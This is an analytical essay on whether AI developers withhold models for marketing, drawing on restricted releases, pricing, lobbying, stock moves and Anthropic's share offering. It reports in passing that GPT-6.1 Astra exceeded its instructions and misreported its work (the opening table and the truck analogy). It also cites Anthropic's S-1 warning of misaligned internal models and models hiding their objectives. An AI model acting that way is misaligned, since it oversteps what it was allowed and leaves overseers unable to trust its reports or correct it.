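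| Gemini 4 Argon (2026) | Misuse for cyberattacks and weapons | Google's own scores and a safety report | Fairwind partners and Google's teams | 13 | Google finished its guardrails, possibly to a timetable |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (2026) | The same | Google's own scores | Selected defenders | 13 | The same |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (2026) | The model exceeded its instructions and misreported its work | Two unfavourable comparisons, without scores | OpenAI's staff | Never | OpenAI cancelled the release |

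The 63-day count for Mythos-class models ends with the release of Claude Fable 5, which gives the public little more hacking help than an older model did. Anthropic has restricted the hacking ability itself since 7 April. By 5 December, that restriction had lasted 242 days, nearly as long as OpenAI took to release all of GPT-2.

The marketing charge combines several claims about what a developer gains from a warning: publicity, investment, higher prices, favour with governments, rules that burden rivals, and distraction from present harms. These claims predict different behaviour, so a case can fit one and contradict another.

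### Publicity and investment

Brian Phillips argued that publicity is a motive in a Ringer article that Naureckas, editor of the media-criticism site FAIR, quotes at length. Ford's chief executive does not give speeches about how lethal a new truck will be, Phillips writes, but AI companies are selling a story about transformative power, and a model too dangerous to release suits that story. Critics can help spread the same story. In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims about its technology but presents them as threats.

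If developers mainly want publicity, we would expect them to announce their restraint loudly and choose dangers that make the product look impressive. Mythos Preview fits this pattern well, since Anthropic advertised a list of famous partners and the thousands of unknown flaws the model had found. *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Paulo Shakarian, who thought that working with those partners "plays really well with the chief security officers of the world" and also considered the project responsible. GPT-2 partly fits, since OpenAI briefed reporters but hedged its claims.

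Phillips's comparison with Ford also helps to explain the exceptions. A truck buyer has no use for the truck's danger to pedestrians, whereas a security team wants a model that can find flaws. GPT-6.1 Astra was more like a truck that sometimes drives somewhere its owner did not choose, and no company would advertise that. The charge of marketing fits the first Claude worst of all, because Anthropic told the public nothing about it for months. Google also gained publicity from its previews of Argon and Carbon, but it did not do so by stressing danger.

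One version of the charge is that the warnings are aimed at investors. Phillips writes that a product that makes life a bit easier "is not a trillion-dollar sales pitch", while one that could destroy humanity is. The timing gives this some support. OpenAI announced GPT-2 a month before it created a for-profit arm and five months before Microsoft invested $1 billion. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview while reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. But these companies are nearly always raising money, so almost any announcement would fall close to a funding round. Google, which pays for its models largely out of its own profits, had much less reason to impress investors this way.

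The companies' leaders also began warning about AI long before they had models to sell. In 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, a column whose author discloses having a fiancé at Anthropic. In 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. These warnings are good evidence that they believe AI is dangerous in general, but they don't show that this belief decided how any particular model was released.

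### Scarcity and price

In June, Low (2026) reposted a comment that "nothing sparks a stronger desire than withholding." A company might therefore restrict a model to charge more for it, or to make customers eager before it goes on sale.

Anthropic charged Glasswing participants about five times as much for Mythos Preview as for its Opus model. The price could reflect scarcity, but Mythos Preview was also expensive to run. In June, however, Anthropic charged 60% less for Mythos 5 than for Mythos Preview, and the same as for Fable 5, although only vetted users could buy Mythos 5. A company exploiting scarcity would charge more for the version that most people cannot get. Google promoted its restricted Flash Cyber model as cheap, and OpenAI was not selling GPT-2.

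There is also little sign that the restriction built up demand. Fable 5 went back on sale on 1 July, so customers could buy it throughout the third quarter. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, November 2026) reports that revenue grew by about 47% over the previous quarter, down from about 144% the quarter before. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists unpopular Opus models, strong competition from OpenAI's Astra, and Fable's data-retention rule among the explanations for the slowdown. If scarcity had created much demand, it would probably have shown in the first full quarter of sales, though growth might have been slower still without the excitement about Mythos.

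### Favour with governments, and rules for rivals

A developer that warns about its own model might hope that officials will treat it as a partner. In February Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Two months later, officials were urging Wall Street banks to test Anthropic's Mythos model, according to reports collected by Platformer. The model's hacking ability plausibly made the government more willing to deal with the company.

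But the same warnings gave officials a reason to control the model. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add partners, and in June Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of the government's order. Fortune (2026) quoted an analyst who thought Anthropic was hurting itself most by getting into such a fight.

The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model* put Anthropic's revenue at an annual rate of more than $47 billion in June. At $47 billion a year, all its products together would have brought in about $2.4 billion during the 19-day shutdown, which is a rough ceiling on the lost sales. The actual loss was probably a small part of that, because customers could still use Anthropic's other models. Even so, a company seeking favour would not have wanted this result. Anthropic did not gain much favour in September either, when Trump called talk of AI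 destroying humanity a hoax.

The investor Michael Burry, who famously bet against the American housing market before 2008, made a different accusation in September. According to *血流成河！芯片产业链蒸发超5000亿美元，特朗普大怒，AI“刹车”风暴如何演绎* (樊, 2026), he wrote that the large developers use risk warnings to suppress smaller competitors. Brian Jacobsen, a strategist at Annex Wealth Management, was also wary of leading companies protecting their position, and wanted calls for caution to be based on evidence rather than fear.

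If this theory is right, developers would lobby for rules that smaller companies can't afford to follow. Some of Amodei's proposals that month fit, such as having independent auditors oversee laboratories' safety work and leaving laboratories free to cooperate on safety standards. A large company can pay for an audit more easily than a small one, and competition authorities normally worry when market leaders agree on standards among themselves. Mowshowitz also reads Anthropic's share prospectus as committing the company to slow down only if the whole industry does. But a company that sincerely feared losing to a careless rival would ask for the same thing.

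OpenAI's lobbying fits poorly with the idea that it wants regulation to burden its rivals. Platformer lists the company's efforts to stop a Californian safety bill, weaken the European Union's AI Act and limit its own liability in Illinois. A company with that motive would probably have welcomed some of these rules. The safety laws that California, New York and Illinois did pass apply mainly to large frontier developers, not to the small companies Burry had in mind.

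None of the five restrictions in the table obliged competitors to do anything. They mostly gave competitors time to catch up. Burry's accusation therefore fits developers' political proposals better than their decisions to withhold models.

### Distraction from present harms

The best-known academic version of the charge came in March 2023 from Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written an influential paper on the risks of large language models. Responding to an open letter that called for a pause in AI development, they argued that talk of powerful future minds draws attention away from harm companies already cause, such as exploiting workers, taking data without permission and concentrating power. Phillips adds that such talk also distracts people from weak products. Google's search engine once told users to put glue on pizza, and people may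 judge such a failure less harshly if they see it as part of a technological revolution.

This criticism applies better to speeches about extinction than to the cases in the table. OpenAI held back GPT-2 over spam, impersonation and fake news, all familiar problems by then. Mythos Preview found flaws in software already in use. Google's researchers kept Imagen from the public in 2022 partly because it reproduced racial and gender stereotypes, the kind of harm Gebru and Bender had been writing about. The complaint about weak products fits GPT-6.1 Astra least, since OpenAI drew attention to the product's faults.

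Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether the distraction works by showing headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. They reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) that headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. A survey experiment measures brief reactions, and legislators or journalists with limited time may still have to choose between the two. But the result counts against the idea that a frightening announcement makes the public forget present harms.

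### What a decision to withhold can signal

Outsiders often cannot test a withheld model, so they have to judge the danger partly from the developer's behaviour. A costly signal can help them because it is hard to fake. The economist Michael Spence gave the standard example in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers can infer ability from a degree, even if the course taught nothing useful, provided that less able people find a degree harder to get. Withholding a model can work similarly if a company loses more by withholding a harmless model than by withholding a dangerous one.

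Suppose, using invented figures, that a company would earn $100 million by releasing a model. If the model is dangerous, releasing it would also cause $70 million in expected losses from lawsuits and scandal, leaving $30 million. Withholding any model, dangerous or harmless, brings publicity and goodwill worth $50 million. The company then does better by withholding a dangerous model ($50 million against $30 million) and releasing a harmless one ($100 million against $50 million), so outsiders can infer that a withheld model is dangerous. But if the publicity and goodwill are worth $120 million, the company does best by withholding every model, and outsiders can't infer from its decision whether a model is dangerous.

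Real companies differ, so some will withhold harmless models and others will release them. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 30 of every 100 new models are dangerous and that developers withhold 80% of the dangerous ones. The chance that a withheld model is dangerous then depends on how often developers withhold harmless ones.

| | If developers withhold 20% of harmless models | If they withhold 60% of harmless models |
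|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models withheld, of 30 | 24 | 24 |
| Harmless models withheld, of 70 | 14 | 42 |
| Chance that a withheld model is dangerous | 24 of 38, or 63% | 24 of 66, or 36% |
| Chance that a released model is dangerous | 6 of 62, or 10% | 6 of 34, or 18% |

Learning that a model was withheld raises the estimated chance that it is dangerous from 30% to 63% if developers seldom withhold harmless models, but only to 36% if they often do so for publicity. The marketing charge is therefore a good reason to treat a restriction as weaker evidence of danger. A restriction would suggest that a model is safer than average only if developers withheld harmless models more often than dangerous ones.

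Independent evidence can make up for a weak signal. If an outside test gives an alarming result four times as often for dangerous models as for harmless ones, one such result raises the estimated probability that a model is dangerous from 36% to about 70%. AISI's tests of Mythos Preview provided this kind of evidence, so the case that the model was dangerous does not depend much on whether Anthropic's restraint was expensive.

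### What the restrictions cost

OpenAI was not selling GPT-2, so withholding it cost little in sales and brought a lot of attention. The decision alone was weak evidence that the model was dangerous. Google gave up some sales of Argon during the preview but still got the publicity of a launch.

The cost of restricting Mythos Preview depends on whether Anthropic had enough computing power to sell it widely. Richard Whaling of the security start-up Charlemagne Labs, who shared Anthropic's worries about misuse, told Nolan that Anthropic probably did not have enough. If so, the company gave up few sales, and the restriction is weaker evidence that the model was dangerous.

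A memo by OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, suggests that at least one rival doubted the commercial value of Anthropic's warnings. Dresser told staff in April that Anthropic's story was "built on fear, restriction" and control by a small elite, and predicted that OpenAI's positive message would win, Platformer reported. She was trying to motivate a sales force, so the memo is not a neutral assessment. Still, if she had thought that fear attracted customers, she would have had reason to copy Anthropic's approach.

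Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra looks more expensive, although OpenAI limited the loss by releasing a successor seven weeks later. Jackson anticipated the claim that OpenAI was only trying to "juice investor and public interest", and replied that investors had been reacting badly to talk about safety and that OpenAI would have noticed this.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that it will sometimes accept a loss for its principles. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that the company paid "a real and continuing price" for one of its safety positions in spring 2026 and rejects the view that it is simply a hypocrite. But Anthropic's willingness to lose government business over surveillance and autonomous weapons doesn't show that restricting Mythos cost it as much.

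### The market falls of September 2026

If warnings attract investment, investors should buy in response to them. A rough test came on Monday 14 September, two days after Amodei published an essay calling on developers to slow the growth of their models' abilities. Altman and Elon Musk had agreed with him over the weekend, and Altman had ruled out selling OpenAI's shares to the public in 2026. Reuters' *AI-linked Asian stocks slump after top lab CEOs call for slowing down* (2026) linked the first falls in these stocks that morning to the warnings.

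| Shares on 14 September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| S&P 500, a broad American index | −0.48% |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | −5.86% |
| Nvidia | −3.36% |
| SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI | −11% |
| CrowdStrike | +13.85% |
| Palo Alto Networks | +13.1% |

*뉴욕증시, 반도체주 급락...'AI 개발 속도조절론' 영향* (정, 2026) gives the figures for American chip shares, and *AI“降速”呼声引爆芯片股抛售潮，美债破5%叠加银行利空，美股遭遇三重利空围剿* (金融界, 2026) gives those for the two security companies. According to 樊, chip and AI hardware companies around the world lost more than $500 billion in value that day.

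Other news was bad too. Yields on ten-year American government bonds passed 5% during the day, their highest level since October 2023, oil cost more than $100 a barrel, and traders expected an interest rate rise that week. Such news affects most companies, but the S&P 500 fell by only half a percent, so it probably explains only a small part of the fall in chip shares. The warnings do not explain all of Nvidia's recent losses either. 郑 (2026), in *AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元*, reported that Nvidia had fallen 8.32% over five trading days, so it had lost about 5% before the essay affected trading.

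Investors sold only some of the stocks connected with AI. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* that Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose, apparently because investors thought these companies could profit by spending less on AI. The security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had both been launch partners in Project Glasswing. So warnings about AI can be good for business, but on this occasion the clearest winners were security companies rather than investors in AI developers.

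The test is limited because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares. The nearest substitute is SoftBank, which also had reason to fall because OpenAI's share sale had become more distant. More importantly, a call to build more slowly means fewer chip orders, while a claim that a finished model is powerful may suggest future sales. The September falls are therefore good evidence against the idea that any frightening statement pleases investors, but weaker evidence about what Anthropic gained from Mythos Preview in April. The effect also seems to have been brief. By 18 September, 钛媒体 had run the headline *AI 减速倡议没能砸垮芯片股*, which says that the call for a slowdown had failed to bring chip shares down.

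Altman's decision to rule out a share sale in 2026 may have been only a small sacrifice for safety, because OpenAI may already have planned to wait. Yicai had reported in an August headline that the company planned to list its shares in 2027.

### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. A prospectus describes a company's business and risks to potential investors, so it should show whether Anthropic used the danger of its models to attract them.

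*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its S-1 of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from the kind of technology it sells. Anthropic wrote that misaligned models used inside the company could undermine its safety research or introduce weaknesses into later models. It also said its ability to measure alignment might decline as models became better at hiding their objectives, and it doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophe.

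Readers disagreed about the significance of the risks disclosed in Anthropic's IPO filing. Nolan thought they were perhaps the wildest set of risks that any company going public had ever disclosed. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing contained little about the risks to people other than investors. The finance professor Jay Ritter cautioned in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are common in such filings.

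The law helps explain why the list of risks is so long. Shareholders can sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of its prospectus, but a company rarely gets into trouble for listing too many. The list is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's fears are sincere, and equally weak evidence that it was using them to sell shares. If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic toned down its warnings about extinction for investors, that is better evidence against a sales motive, because a company that thought such warnings would sell shares would have had no reason to tone them down.

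Anthropic had a strong motive to raise money. By Mowshowitz's count, it had $131 billion on hand and had committed to spend about $800 billion on computing. On 19 November it sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, and the price rose 17% that day (*Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, Associated Press, November 2026). This valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, 4.6 times the $380 billion valuation investors had agreed to in a February funding round.

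Revenue growth explains most of that increase. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $30 billion when it announced Mythos Preview, after rising 58% in March alone, which implies about $19 billion at the end of February. The $17 billion it took in the third quarter comes to $68 billion a year, 3.6 times the February figure. If the company's value had only kept pace with revenue, it would have reached nearly $1.4 trillion. The remaining 30% or so could reflect expectations of further growth, market sentiment, or the reputation that Mythos gave the company, and nobody can tell from the price alone how much each contributed.

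The offering shows that a warning about extinction did not put investors off, but they may have bought the shares despite the warning rather than because of it. Later trading doesn't show which. The shares fell below $83 within a week, according to Thomas Terrats in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (Fortune, December 2026), and by 4 December they were about 45% above that price. News about what Anthropic's models could do was mixed in that first week, when the company released its proof of the Riemann hypothesis and Axios reported that employees feared its internal models.

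Financial analysts treated safety as both an asset and a cost. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* described safety as central to Anthropic's brand, but told investors to watch whether safeguards would delay releases or limit earnings from its best models. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted that some investors might pay less for the shares because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against a stated public purpose.

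Anthropic's new shareholders have little power to change that balance. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake can choose most of the board. Investors who want Anthropic to release a withheld model can sell their shares, but they can't outvote the founders. This makes it harder for outsiders to pressure Anthropic into releasing a model, but does less to counter the founders' own financial interest in a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

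### A profitable warning can still be true

The comment that Low reposted describes the Mythos announcement as clever marketing, and also says that Anthropic "was right to treat it seriously". Both can be true, because a company can profit from public worry about a real risk. Judging how serious the risk is requires evidence about the risk itself, not about whether the company profits from it.

Marcus quotes a friend who thought it impossible to separate real concern from fear used as marketing. That is often true of motives, which may be mixed even in the decision-maker's own mind, but it is less true of the danger. AISI could measure how far Mythos Preview got through a simulated network without knowing why Anthropic had restricted the model, and software maintainers could confirm or reject the flaws it reported.

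Motives matter most for the parts of a claim that nobody else has checked. A company that benefits from alarm is more likely to publish its most striking examples and round up its estimates. Claude's inflated severity ratings, which supported some of Anthropic's early claims about Mythos Preview, are an example. Commercial interest seems to have led to this sort of exaggeration more than to invention.

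The same commercial interest can lead a company to understate a danger. OpenAI promoted GPT-6 Astra as unusually well aligned less than four weeks before AISI published its worrying results. Reassuring claims from a company with something to sell need checking as much as its warnings do.
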